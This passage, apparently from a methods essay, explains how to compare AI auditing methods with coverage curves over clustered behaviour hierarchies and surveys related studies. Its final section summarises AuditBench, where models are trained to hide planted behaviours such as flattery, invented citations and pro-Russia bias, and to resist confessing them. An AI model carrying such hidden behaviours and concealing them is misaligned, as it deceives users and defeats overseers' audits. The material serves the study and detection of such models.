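|---|---|---|---|
| Most Ambiguous | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.738 |
| Most Positive | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| The team's own | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.843 |
| Most Ambiguous minus Most Positive | +0.072 | +0.028 | −0.026 |

Most Ambiguous covers more of the clusters than Most Positive when the clusters are broad, but fewer when they are narrow. This fits the condition for crossing. Most Positive finds many images of the category, but they tend to look alike. Most Ambiguous mainly shows the user images from outside the category, but the category images it does find seem to be more varied.

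The area under each curve doesn't show that the ranking reverses. If we join the points with straight lines on a linear axis from K = 16 to K = 64, the average height is 0.79 for Most Ambiguous and 0.77 for Most Positive. A reader who saw only these two numbers would choose Most Ambiguous, even if they needed the finest level of detail.

The study is only a partial test of the proposal, and the reversal itself is uncertain:

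- The team clustered the images separately for each K, so the three levels are not cuts of one tree.
- The table has no confidence intervals, and the leads at K = 32 and K = 64 are both under 0.03. The same reversal appears after 5 and 15 rounds, but those figures come from earlier stages of the same searches, so they add little independent evidence.
- The team's own strategy dominates the other two in this table, but its lead over Most Ambiguous at K = 16 is only 0.001.
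- The clusters contain images. Language-model behaviours may spread across a hierarchy quite differently.

The mix of categories may also change with K. The paper says fewer categories are large enough to cluster at higher K, but also that in a category with fewer than K images, each image counts as its own cluster. After 15 rounds, Most Positive generally did better on small categories and Most Ambiguous on large ones. If the team left out the small categories, Most Ambiguous should have gained at K = 64, so leaving them out would not explain the reversal. If the team kept them, the score was plain recall for more categories at K = 64, which could explain part of the reversal.

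### How far can the weights move?

When two curves cross, it helps to know whether a slight change of weights would reverse the ranking or only a drastic one. Foster and colleagues have a simple measure of this. Let L be the leading method's advantage in area with the chosen weights, and let R be the other method's largest lead at any single cut. Then

r = L / (L + R)

Let r be the largest share of the total weight that an evaluator can take from the cuts, in proportion to their weights, and redistribute in any way without reversing the order of the two methods. The worst case is putting the whole share on the cut where the lower-ranked method has its largest lead. If the curves don't cross, r is 100%.

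With equal weights, method A leads method B by 0.078, and B's largest lead, at the leaves, is 0.3125, so r is 20%. In the image study, Most Ambiguous leads by 0.017 on the linear axis and Most Positive's largest lead is 0.026, so r is 40%. For Ireland's lead over Canada, r was only 14.3%.

Reporting r next to the area would show readers that the ranking depends on the weights, but not which weights are right. A high r also should not reassure someone whose decision depends on the one cut where the order reverses.

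### ROC curves

Researchers who test classifiers have long had to deal with crossing curves. A fraud detector, for example, scores each transaction, and its user chooses a threshold above which it flags them. A ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of frauds caught against the share of legitimate transactions flagged by mistake. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

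Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, warns that a classifier can have a larger AUC than another that is better over almost the whole range of thresholds people will use. Hand expects curves to cross often because researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. When Provost and colleagues compared classifiers on ten datasets, a single classifier dominated the rest on only one of them.

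Hand's main objection to AUC is that it implicitly weights costs differently for different classifiers. The best threshold depends on how costly a missed fraud is compared with a false alarm. If users always choose the best threshold for their costs, AUC is equivalent to an average loss over many possible costs, but the weights in that average depend on the classifier's own scores. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

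Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same cost weights for every classifier. On a small set of bank customers, one of two classifiers had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035).

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that the problem comes from assuming users always choose the best threshold. They instead set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case and treat all costs as equally likely. Under these assumptions, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, and the cost weights no longer depend on the classifier.

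This dispute about thresholds has no direct equivalent for coverage, because a cut is a property of the behaviour hierarchy, not a setting of the audit method. But Hand's requirement that methods be compared using the same measure still applies. The area under a coverage curve meets this requirement when both methods use the same tree and the same axis. Building a separate tree from each method's findings would violate it.

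If each method were scored with different weights, dominance would not guarantee a higher score. For example, method A dominates a method with just one finding in each half of the 16-leaf tree, but A scores 0.367 with weights proportional to the number of clusters, while the other method scores 0.469 with equal weights.

The ROC literature also suggests a sensible way to choose the weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe averages that weight each threshold according to how likely people are to use it. An evaluator could similarly weight each cut by how many readers need to make a decision at that level. Suppose some readers of an audit are regulators who need the coverage at k = 4, and the rest are engineers who need the recall at the leaves. Method A leads by 0.25 at k = 4 and trails by 0.3125 at the leaves, so it has the higher average if regulators make up more than 56% of the readers.

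### Lorenz curves

Economists use Lorenz curves to compare income inequality. They rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal. The further it sags below the diagonal, the greater the inequality.

In 1970, Tony Atkinson proposed a family of inequality measures with an adjustable parameter, inequality aversion. A higher value gives more weight to the incomes of poor people. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains the accompanying theorem that if two Lorenz curves don't cross, Atkinson's measure ranks the distributions in the same order at every level of inequality aversion. When the curves do cross, some pair of sensible inequality measures will rank the two distributions in opposite orders (*Lorenz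 curves interpretations of the Bruss-Duerinckx theorem for resource dependent branching processes*, 2017).

In practice, Lorenz curves often cross. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, examined income data for 12 countries from around 1950 and found crossings in 50 of the 66 pairs. The curves for West Germany and Barbados crossed three times. Common measures of inequality disagreed strongly, with Sweden ranking fourth and India eleventh on the Gini coefficient, which comes from the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, but India third and Sweden eleventh on the standard deviation of the logarithm of income.

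Atkinson's theorem covers more than weighted averages of a curve's height. It relies on the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Auditors have no equally accepted principle about whether scattered findings are better than concentrated ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to coverage, but auditors can still follow Atkinson's practice of stating the value judgement as a number.

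For example, an evaluator could weight each cut of the 16-leaf tree in proportion to k^α, where k is the number of clusters. The weights are equal when α is 0 and proportional to k when α is 1. Method A has the larger area when α is below about 0.33, and method B does when α is above that.

Few readers will have an opinion about α, but economists have a way to make such parameters concrete. Creedy describes Atkinson's thought experiment of carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. If the richer person has twice the income, someone with an inequality aversion of 1 would accept losing half the money on the way, while someone with an aversion of 0.2 would accept losing only 13%.

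In the equivalent trade-off for coverage, a reader gives up 8^α percentage points at k = 2 for one point at the leaves, because the finest cut has eight times as many clusters. When α is 0.33, this is about two points. A reader who would give up more than two should prefer method B, and one who would give up less should prefer method A.

A and B have only one such switching point because their curves cross only once. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) develops a weaker form of dominance for Lorenz curves that cross once, and coverage curves that cross once also allow a weaker rule. Suppose X leads at all the coarser cuts, Y leads at all the finer ones, and X has the larger area. X will still have the larger area if the evaluator shifts the weights towards coarser cuts, meaning that the ratio of new weight to old never rises with k. The shift multiplies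 each of X's leads by at least as much as any of Y's, so X's total advantage remains at least as large as its total disadvantage.

Because method A leads B with equal weights, this rule implies that it also leads with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from coarsest to finest, so the evaluator doesn't need a second comparison. If the curves cross several times, the order may change back and forth as α rises, and the evaluator needs to describe each range of cuts separately.

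When one curve is above the other almost everywhere, economists call this "almost" dominance. Zheng (2018) introduced a coefficient for such cases with Lorenz curves, and *Almost Dominance* (2023) extends the idea, adding confidence intervals. A similar coefficient could help with agglomerative trees, where tiny crossings are likely. But the evaluator would still need to check whether any decision depends on the few cuts where the order reverses.

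### Comparing two methods in practice

An evaluator can compare two audit methods in four steps:

1. Plot the difference between their curves at every cut, using the same tree and the same rule for covering a cluster.
2. Find the cuts between which the difference changes sign.
3. Work out which decisions depend on the cuts on each side.
4. Pool the two methods' findings and test whether the combination does better than either method alone.

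A plot of the difference between the two curves shows a crossing as a change of sign, which is easier to see than a crossing between two nearly equal curves. The plot needs error bands, since a small crossing may only reflect the choice of sample.

The evaluator should report the crossing as a range, such as 4 to 8 clusters for methods A and B, because interpolation would give false precision. In the image study, a straight line between the two finest points puts the crossing at about K = 49 on a linear axis and K = 46 on a logarithmic one, but the team measured nothing between 32 and 64. Examples of clusters on each side of the crossing are also useful, because readers can judge "flattery" and "praising a weak poem" more easily than a value of k.

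Method A is the better choice for someone looking for unknown kinds of failure, because it has higher coverage at the coarse levels of the hierarchy. Method B has higher coverage at the fine levels, so it better suits someone who needs a long list of specific faults to repair.

However, if an auditor wants a full list within one known kind of failure, the curve for the whole tree can mislead them. They should draw a separate curve for that branch. The table gives separate curves for the two halves of the 16-leaf tree.

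| Branch | Method | Quarters | Pairs | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours 1–8 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviours 9–16 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Method A dominates in one half and method B in the other, so the crossing disappears. An auditor interested in behaviours 1 to 8 should use method A, even though B has much higher recall overall.

A crossing also shows that the methods complement each other. A method that leads at some cut covers a cluster there that the other does not, so it has at least one finding that the other lacks. When the curves cross, each method leads at some cut, so each has a finding that the other lacks, and the curve for their pooled findings dominates both originals. Methods A and B together find ten different behaviours, and their pooled coverage is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.625.

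Two methods together should find more than one, since they also take more work. A fairer test would give each method half of the budget and compare the pooled result with what either achieves on the full budget. An evaluator who has only the finished lists can at least keep the number of findings the same. For example, adding a random five of method B's other seven findings to method A's three gives a list of eight, as many as B's. Its coverage is 1 at k = 2 and k = 4, 0.73 on average at k = 8, and 0.5 at the leaves, so its average curve still dominates both methods' curves.

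The image study includes a comparison on equal budgets, in which the user labels ten images per round with every strategy. The team's own strategy, which combines the preferences for likely positives and for ambiguous images, led at all three values of K, though only barely at K = 16.

Pooling can help even when one curve dominates the other. Method C dominates method B under the one-finding rule, but B found four even-numbered behaviours that C missed. Pooling the two methods raises recall from 50% to 75%, so an auditor shouldn't discard a method just because its curve is lower everywhere.

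## How far does the curve depend on the clustering and the sample?

So far we have taken the behaviour hierarchy as given and assumed that the evaluator put every finding in the right cluster. In a real audit, a different clustering algorithm would produce a different tree, the census would miss rare behaviours, and some findings would end up in the wrong clusters. The tree could also favour a method that relies on the same model or data as the tree does. Any of these problems can change a coverage curve, and some can reverse the ranking of two methods.

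### One set of behaviours, three trees

Agglomerative clustering chooses which clusters to merge using a rule for measuring the distance between them, called the *linkage*. *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms* (2026) describes three common choices. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair of members, one from each cluster. Complete linkage uses the farthest such pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all such pairs.

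Suppose a census has five behaviours on a line, with p at 0, q at 10, r at 25, s at 46 and t at 70. All three linkages start by merging p and q. The distance from r to s is 21, and the distance from r to the pair p and q is 15 under single linkage, 20 under average linkage and 25 under complete linkage. Single and average linkage therefore add r to the pair, while complete linkage merges r with s. Single and average linkage differ at the next step, when single linkage adds s to the cluster of p, q and r, and average linkage merges s with t.

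Method F finds r and s, and method G finds q and r.

| Linkage | Three clusters | Two clusters | F at k = 2 | F at k = 3 | G at k = 2 | G at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | pqr, s, t | pqrs, t | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Average | pqr, s, t | pqr, st | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Complete | pq, rs, t | pq, rst | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

Methods F and G tie at k = 4 and at the leaves in every tree. With the same behaviours, distances and findings, F dominates G under single and average linkage, but G dominates F under complete linkage. When one method dominates another, changing the weights cannot reverse their ranking, but changing the tree can.

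Single linkage tends to produce long chains, in which one cluster absorbs its neighbours one at a time, while complete linkage produces compact clusters. *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) describes average linkage as a balance between the two, which makes it a reasonable default. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) compares five linkages on two numerical representations of text and finds that Ward's linkage gives the most consistent merge heights with both. However, consistent merge heights don't show that the clusters correspond to behaviours people would recognise.

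### How stable are clusterings of text?

The choice of embedding model and language model can also change the tree, and the effect of each depends on its role in the clustering. In the clustering method of *RAILS* (2026), embeddings only suggest candidate clusters, and a language model makes the final choice. Swapping the embedding model changed the average score on one clustering-quality measure by about one point at most, while swapping the language model changed it by several. In Clio, the embedding model probably has the most influence at the fine cuts, while Claude, which chooses the parents, probably has the most at the coarse ones.

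The step that turns conversations into short descriptions matters too. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) groups real chat prompts by how people express their requests, using features that Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the extraction under a stricter standard, it rejected 7.5% of the prompts that the first model had accepted. The data still had six underlying dimensions, but some of the original ones had merged and others had split.

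A language model can group the same items differently each time it runs, even with the same settings. Researchers often compare two groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model clustered the same items five times, and the ARI between runs was 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) sorted 12,747 online posts into 50 topics, running each method three times. The ARI between runs was 0.53 for a method based on a language model, 0.87 for BERTopic, which clusters embeddings, and 0.14 for LDA, an older statistical method.

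Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked Claude Fable 5 to find the main themes in a set of customer comments and repeated each request up to ten times. They measured change as theme churn, which is 0 if two runs return the same themes and 1 if they have none in common. With 1,000 comments, the average churn was 0.62, but it depended heavily on how similar two theme names had to be to count as the same theme. A loose threshold gave 0.44 and a strict one gave 0.81.

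Churn fell to 0.15 when an agent instead looked up themes in a stored taxonomy. An evaluator can similarly store one behaviour hierarchy and use it for every audit, which makes the results comparable. But Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back. Curves from a single stored tree therefore don't show how much the result depends on that tree.

Rankings may be more stable than the clusters. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranks embedding models by how well their clusters match people's. The rank correlation was 0.96 when the clustering algorithm changed and 0.91 when a statistical rule chose the number of clusters. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) compares several ways of describing groups of scientific publications. Coverage scores were higher with one embedding model than with another, but the ranking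 of the methods stayed similar.

Rankings of methods that perform similarly are less reliable. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) uses text to group employment data into between 2 and 10 clusters, and recomputes the chance level for each number of clusters. A text-based method always came first, but the order among three of the text-based methods kept changing.

These results suggest that an evaluator should trust a large difference between two audit methods more than either method's absolute coverage. The evaluator can find out what a result depends on by changing one clustering choice at a time, as *TRACE* (2026) does with a set of research activities. In that study, two language models independently sorted 56 activities into similar families with different boundaries.

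### Equal height does not mean equal detail

Clusters at the same horizontal cut can be narrow in one branch and broad in another, and Ward's linkage shows why. It merges the two clusters that would add least to the variance within clusters. If they have a and b members and their centres are a distance d apart, the cost of merging them is

ab / (a + b) × d²

Under Ward's linkage, merging two single items at a distance of 1 adds 0.5 to the within-cluster sum of squares. Merging two clusters of 100 items each adds the same amount if their centres are only 0.1 apart. A cut just below the height of these merges keeps both pairs separate, although the two clusters are ten times closer together than the two items. Ward's linkage therefore tends to divide crowded parts of the tree more finely than sparse ones.

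Average linkage doesn't multiply distances by cluster size in this way, but the distances can still be a poor measure of how similar two behaviours are. Descriptions of two coding errors may be close together because they share technical vocabulary, even if a programmer would have to fix the errors separately. Two examples of the same kind of flattery may be farther apart because one is about a poem and the other about a business plan.

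An evaluator can check for this by showing people pairs of neighbouring clusters from several branches at the same cut and asking whether the distinctions seem equally fine. If they don't, a selection of clusters from different depths is a useful addition to the curve.

### Behaviours missing from the census

A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. Minimum cluster sizes remove more rare behaviours. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used Clio to match a million Claude conversations to occupational tasks, and excluded any task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. The same rule would exclude a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because it would appear only about ten times in the sample.

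Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how complete a sample is. Let n be the number of conversations in the census, f₁ the number of behaviours seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Sample completeness is the share of all conversations, including those outside the sample, that belong to behaviours in the census. It is approximately

1 − f₁/n

If many behaviours have appeared only once, the next conversation is quite likely to show a new one.

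Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation of phylogenetic diversity*, also estimate the number of unseen species. In a large sample, the estimate is about f₁² / (2f₂). This is a lower bound, so the true number may be higher.

Suppose an evaluator finds 200 behaviours in 1,000 conversations, 60 of them once and 20 twice. Completeness is about 94%, but at least 60² / (2 × 20) = 90 behaviours are probably missing. The table applies the same formula to broader clusters in an imagined census.

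| Cut | Clusters seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated unseen | Covered by the method | Coverage of the census | Coverage including unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Middle | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 75% | 71% |
| Leaves | 200 | 60 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 50% | 34% |

The correction does not change coverage at the top of the hierarchy but lowers it by about a third at the leaves. The corrected figure is an upper limit if the method has no findings outside the census, because the number of unseen behaviours is a minimum. Weighted coverage changes much less, since the unseen behaviours together account for only about 6% of conversations.

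The same approach can predict what a larger sample would add. By the extrapolation formula of Chao and colleagues, another 1,000 conversations should reveal about 44 of the 90 missing behaviours. The formula is generally reliable up to twice the original sample size.

The method extends to trees by replacing the numbers of species with branch lengths. Let g₁ be the total length of the branches that lead to exactly one sampled individual, and g₂ the total length of those that lead to exactly two. The missing branch length is at least about g₁² / (2g₂).

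At one site in an Australian national park, observers recorded 307 birds of 38 species. The observed tree had a total branch length of 1,417 million years, with g₁ = 222 and g₂ = 170, so the formula gives a missing length of 145 million years. Sample completeness was 98.4%, but the observed birds represented about 91% of the estimated total branch length. That total is uncertain, with a standard error of 231 million years. An evaluator could use the same calculation to correct the denominator of Faith's measure, which is the share of the tree's branch length that has been found.

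Chao and colleagues also recommend comparing samples at equal completeness as well as at equal size. An evaluator with a census for each of two models can reduce the more complete census to the completeness of the other before comparing the curves.

These estimates require deciding when two conversations show the same behaviour before counting f₁ and f₂. If an algorithm has to produce exactly k clusters, the number of clusters with one conversation depends partly on k. The counts must also come from the data before any minimum cluster size is applied. Deleting every cluster with fewer than 15 conversations makes f₁ and f₂ zero, and the formula then wrongly estimates that the census is complete. Publishing the two counts would reveal very little about any user.

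### Errors in matching findings to clusters

Each finding has to be placed in the tree, and narrow clusters are easier to confuse. In the study of occupational tasks, Claude placed conversations in a hierarchy with 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 at the base. Reviewers checked 150 placements and accepted 95.3% at the top, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the base.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement by level for taxonomies of software problems. Researchers had written some of the taxonomies, and two automated methods generated the rest. TnT-LLM uses a language model throughout, while CLIMB clusters embeddings before a language model names the groups. Three language models then independently assigned each item to a category.

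Seven of the datasets had taxonomies with more than one level. For both automated methods, agreement was lower at the bottom level than at the top on all seven datasets. The same was true for five of the seven taxonomies written by researchers. In one four-level example, agreement under TnT-LLM fell from 0.47 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

People sometimes find narrow categories only slightly harder to apply than broad ones. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, two people agreed on the topic of 76% of prompts when they had 7 topics to choose from, and on 73% when they had 25. Agreement between a person and the language model fell more, from 67% to about 59%.

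Matching errors can make fine coverage too high or too low. Suppose a method has found one behaviour in a census of 200 and supplies 20 transcripts of it. If the evaluator matches each transcript separately and gets 14% wrong, it will assign about three to other leaves. If each of those goes to a different leaf, the method appears to have found nearly four behaviours, and its leaf coverage rises from 0.5% to 1.9%.

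Suppose another method has found 180 of the 200 behaviours and supplies one transcript of each. About 155 go to the right leaf. If the other 25 land at random, only about five reach a leaf that isn't already covered, so leaf coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

Misassignment affects coarse cuts less, because a transcript in the wrong leaf may still be in the right broad cluster. With the error rates from the occupational hierarchy, about two thirds of the transcripts misassigned at the base are in the right cluster at the top.

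An evaluator can reduce these errors by having two people or models match every finding without knowing which method produced it. The evaluator should publish the agreement at each level and recheck uncertain cases. In the study of chat prompts, the language model agreed with one annotator on 89% of the prompts the annotator felt sure about, but on only 41% of the least certain ones.

Requiring two matching transcripts for each leaf would remove most isolated errors, though it would also penalise a method that supplies only one transcript per behaviour. This requirement wouldn't help when two leaves overlap. For a build failure caused by a network timeout, CLIMB created both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models split between them. It is better to merge such leaves before computing the curve. If agreement is poor throughout a level, the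 curve should stop at the level above.

### When the tree favours a method

If an evaluator builds the census only from method F's findings, F will cover every cluster at every cut, even if it has found little of the model's behaviour. Pooling findings from several methods helps, but still disadvantages any method outside the pool, because the census omits behaviours that only that method finds.

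Some auditing methods may choose prompts that are far apart according to an embedding model. If the evaluator builds the tree with the same model, these methods' findings will probably be spread across the tree's clusters too. Their curves will then be high partly because the methods and the tree measure difference in the same way.

If the method and the census use the same language model to read transcripts, any behaviour the model misses will be absent from both, so the curve won't show the gap.

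Using the same model doesn't always cause a measurable bias. Nakashima and colleagues found no significant difference between the quality scores that language models gave their own taxonomies and the scores they gave others. But the study tested only quality scores, and a method could still gain coverage from a tree that makes the same distinctions as it does.

The safest approach is to build the tree before the audit, from separate conversations, with a language model and an embedding model that none of the methods uses. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can build several trees with different models. If method F leads by 12 points on the tree built with its own embedding model and by 2 points on the others, 2 points is the better estimate of its lead.

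### Trees that pass the usual quality checks

The usual checks of a tree's quality can miss serious faults, as *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (Chellingi, G and Bagal, October 2026) shows. The study compared six taxonomies of customer feedback, three for a set of 1,940 records and three for a set of 5,000. For each set, one taxonomy was already in commercial use, and an AI coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other two in separate runs with identical instructions.

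A language model checked whether each name fitted its description, whether each description was adequate, whether each category belonged under its parent, and whether neighbouring categories were distinct. All six taxonomies passed. Another model checked how many terms from the product's documentation each taxonomy covered. On the smaller set, the generated taxonomies scored 0.74 and 0.86, against 0.72 for the one in use. On the larger set, they scored 0.91 and 0.90, against 0.80.

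Chellingi and colleagues then measured the trees as wholes, without using a language model, and found large differences:

- In the generated trees, between 97.7% and 100% of the leaf names repeated the full name of a broader category. In the trees already in use, the figures were 13.9% and 2.9%.
- In one generated tree, all 158 categories at the second level had exactly one child, so the third level made no new distinctions.
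- Between 35% and 76% of records fell under more than one top-level category in the generated trees, compared with about 20% in the others.

The tree with the 158 single children also had the largest share of records (76%) that fell under several top-level categories. Its top-level divisions kept related problems together less well than a random division would. Yet it had the highest term coverage on the smaller set. Creating a category for every term in the documentation is an easy way to raise that score, even if the categories don't form a sensible tree.

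Faults in the clustering can distort a coverage curve. If most transcripts belong to several top-level clusters, a single finding can count as covering more than one of them, and coverage at the coarse levels will be too high. A level that adds no new distinctions repeats the previous point on the curve and gives that point extra weight in an average over levels.

One of the study's other measures isn't suitable for coverage curves because it favours taxonomies in which a category can have several parents. Both trees in use had dozens of such categories. Multiple parents may suit customer feedback, but a coverage curve needs each cluster to have only one.

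The comparison with the trees in use is not entirely fair, because the pipeline that built them included checks similar to the new measures. The difference between the two generated trees for the smaller set is stronger evidence. The same agent built both from the same instructions, but 50% of records fell under several top-level categories in one and 76% in the other. The study tested only one agent, and it did not test whether the measures predict how useful a taxonomy is to its users. Still, the measures take little compute, and the last two are worth running on any generated behaviour hierarchy.

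### Error bands for two curves

To see how much all these errors matter together, an evaluator can repeat the whole calculation many times:

1. Draw users at random, with replacement, and take all their conversations.
2. Build a new tree from these conversations, with a fresh run of the language model and a random choice from a list of reasonable linkages, embeddings and prompts.
3. Match both methods' findings to the new tree, using a randomly chosen matcher for each finding on which the matchers disagree.
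4. Recompute both curves and the difference between them at every cut.

The evaluator should sample by user rather than by conversation because one person's conversations tend to be alike. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses 202 conversations from four users. Of 67 statistical relationships, 35 held up when the analysis resampled conversations. When it resampled users, 15 of those 35 no longer held up, and six others did. Four users are too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison shows how much the choice of unit can affect the results.

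When the evaluator draws users with replacement, a behaviour that only one user encountered will be missing from about 37% of the draws, so the new trees will have fewer leaves than the original. Copies of the same conversation should count as extra weight, because treating them as separate items would create false leaves. The evaluator can repeat the exercise with random halves of the users, drawn without replacement, to check whether the copies affect the result.

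It also helps to measure how much the trees themselves change. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) clusters mathematical proofs by approach, then clusters smaller subsets and compares the results. When the model worked from short summaries, the two clusterings agreed on whether to group two proofs together for about 88% of pairs, which was more consistent than the alternatives. As the paper points out, a clustering that put every proof in one group would be perfectly consistent, so stability alone doesn't make a tree good.

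Chao and colleagues used 200 repetitions for their error bands. Building 200 trees would cost about $7,300 with TnT-LLM or $240 with CLIMB, based on the average costs of $36.52 and $1.19 that Nakashima and colleagues report for a four-level taxonomy of 483 discussions.

Both curves must come from the same tree in each repetition. A tree with many small clusters may lower both curves but leave the difference between them almost unchanged. Separate error bands would not show that the difference is stable, and they may overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

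For each cut, the evaluator should report how often each method led and how often they tied. The evaluator should also count the repetitions in which the curves cross, because the results at separate cuts don't determine that number. If method X leads at ten clusters in 80% of the repetitions and method Y leads at the leaves in 80%, both could be true in anything from 60% to 80% of the repetitions. If neither method leads much more often than the other at some cut, the evaluator should report no clear winner there.

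Repeating the calculation while varying one source of error at a time shows what to improve. If most of the variation comes from which users were sampled, the evaluator needs more conversations. If it comes from the matching, they need clearer leaves or better matchers. If it comes from the choice of tree, more data may not help, and the evaluator should show the curves from several trees.

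## What do published studies of AI systems report about coverage at different levels?

Published studies of AI systems usually report only part of the data needed for a coverage curve. Some give enough numbers for a partial curve, and for others, one could be drawn from data already collected.

### London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how many concepts an interpretability method finds inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

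To test whether a dictionary contained a concept, the team gave the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that responded most strongly to the end of the prompt. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists did not count as a feature for Feynman.

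Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. That figure is the coverage at one cut, the level of boroughs. At the next level up, where London is a single cluster, one borough feature is enough for full coverage. The model can also name dozens of streets in many of the boroughs, but the team doesn't report coverage for streets.

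Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appears in text. The team tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated each concept's frequency in data similar to the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/F, where F is the number of live features. A feature is "dead" if it never responds in a sample of 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The shares of dead features give these approximate thresholds, by our calculation:

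| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Dictionary size also overstates progress, because the largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

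A larger dictionary has finer units, but it does not make the behaviour hierarchy finer. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In a tree of cities, all eleven features cover the same cluster that one feature covered. They could raise coverage only at a finer cut, where San Francisco divides into neighbourhoods or landmarks.

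Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest. The total number of features doesn't distinguish the breadth that new concepts can add from the depth that splitting can add. A coverage curve for each dictionary, drawn on one shared tree of concepts, would distinguish them, but Templeton and colleagues instead compare the dictionaries concept by concept.

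The borough figure can miss concepts that the model represents through a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. Finding a feature for a concept also doesn't establish that the feature affects behaviour. Researchers have to show that changing the feature changes what the model does, as the team did for some features.

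The online commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the probability that a concept is present when its feature activates, which Anthropic's team calls specificity, from the probability that the dictionary contains an important feature at all. Only the second is coverage, and a dictionary could have excellent specificity while missing most of the features an auditor needs.

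### Planted behaviours in AuditBench

Nobody knows the full list of behaviours to be found in an ordinary model, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses models with planted behaviours. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

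An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questions a model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any guess is right. The team ran 16 investigations per model for each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 per set. These are some of the success rates:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
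| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. The investigator could also read conversations between the model and Petri, a separate auditing agent. Honesty steering alters the model's internal activity to make the model more honest.

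The success rate also depended on how the team planted and concealed a behaviour. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

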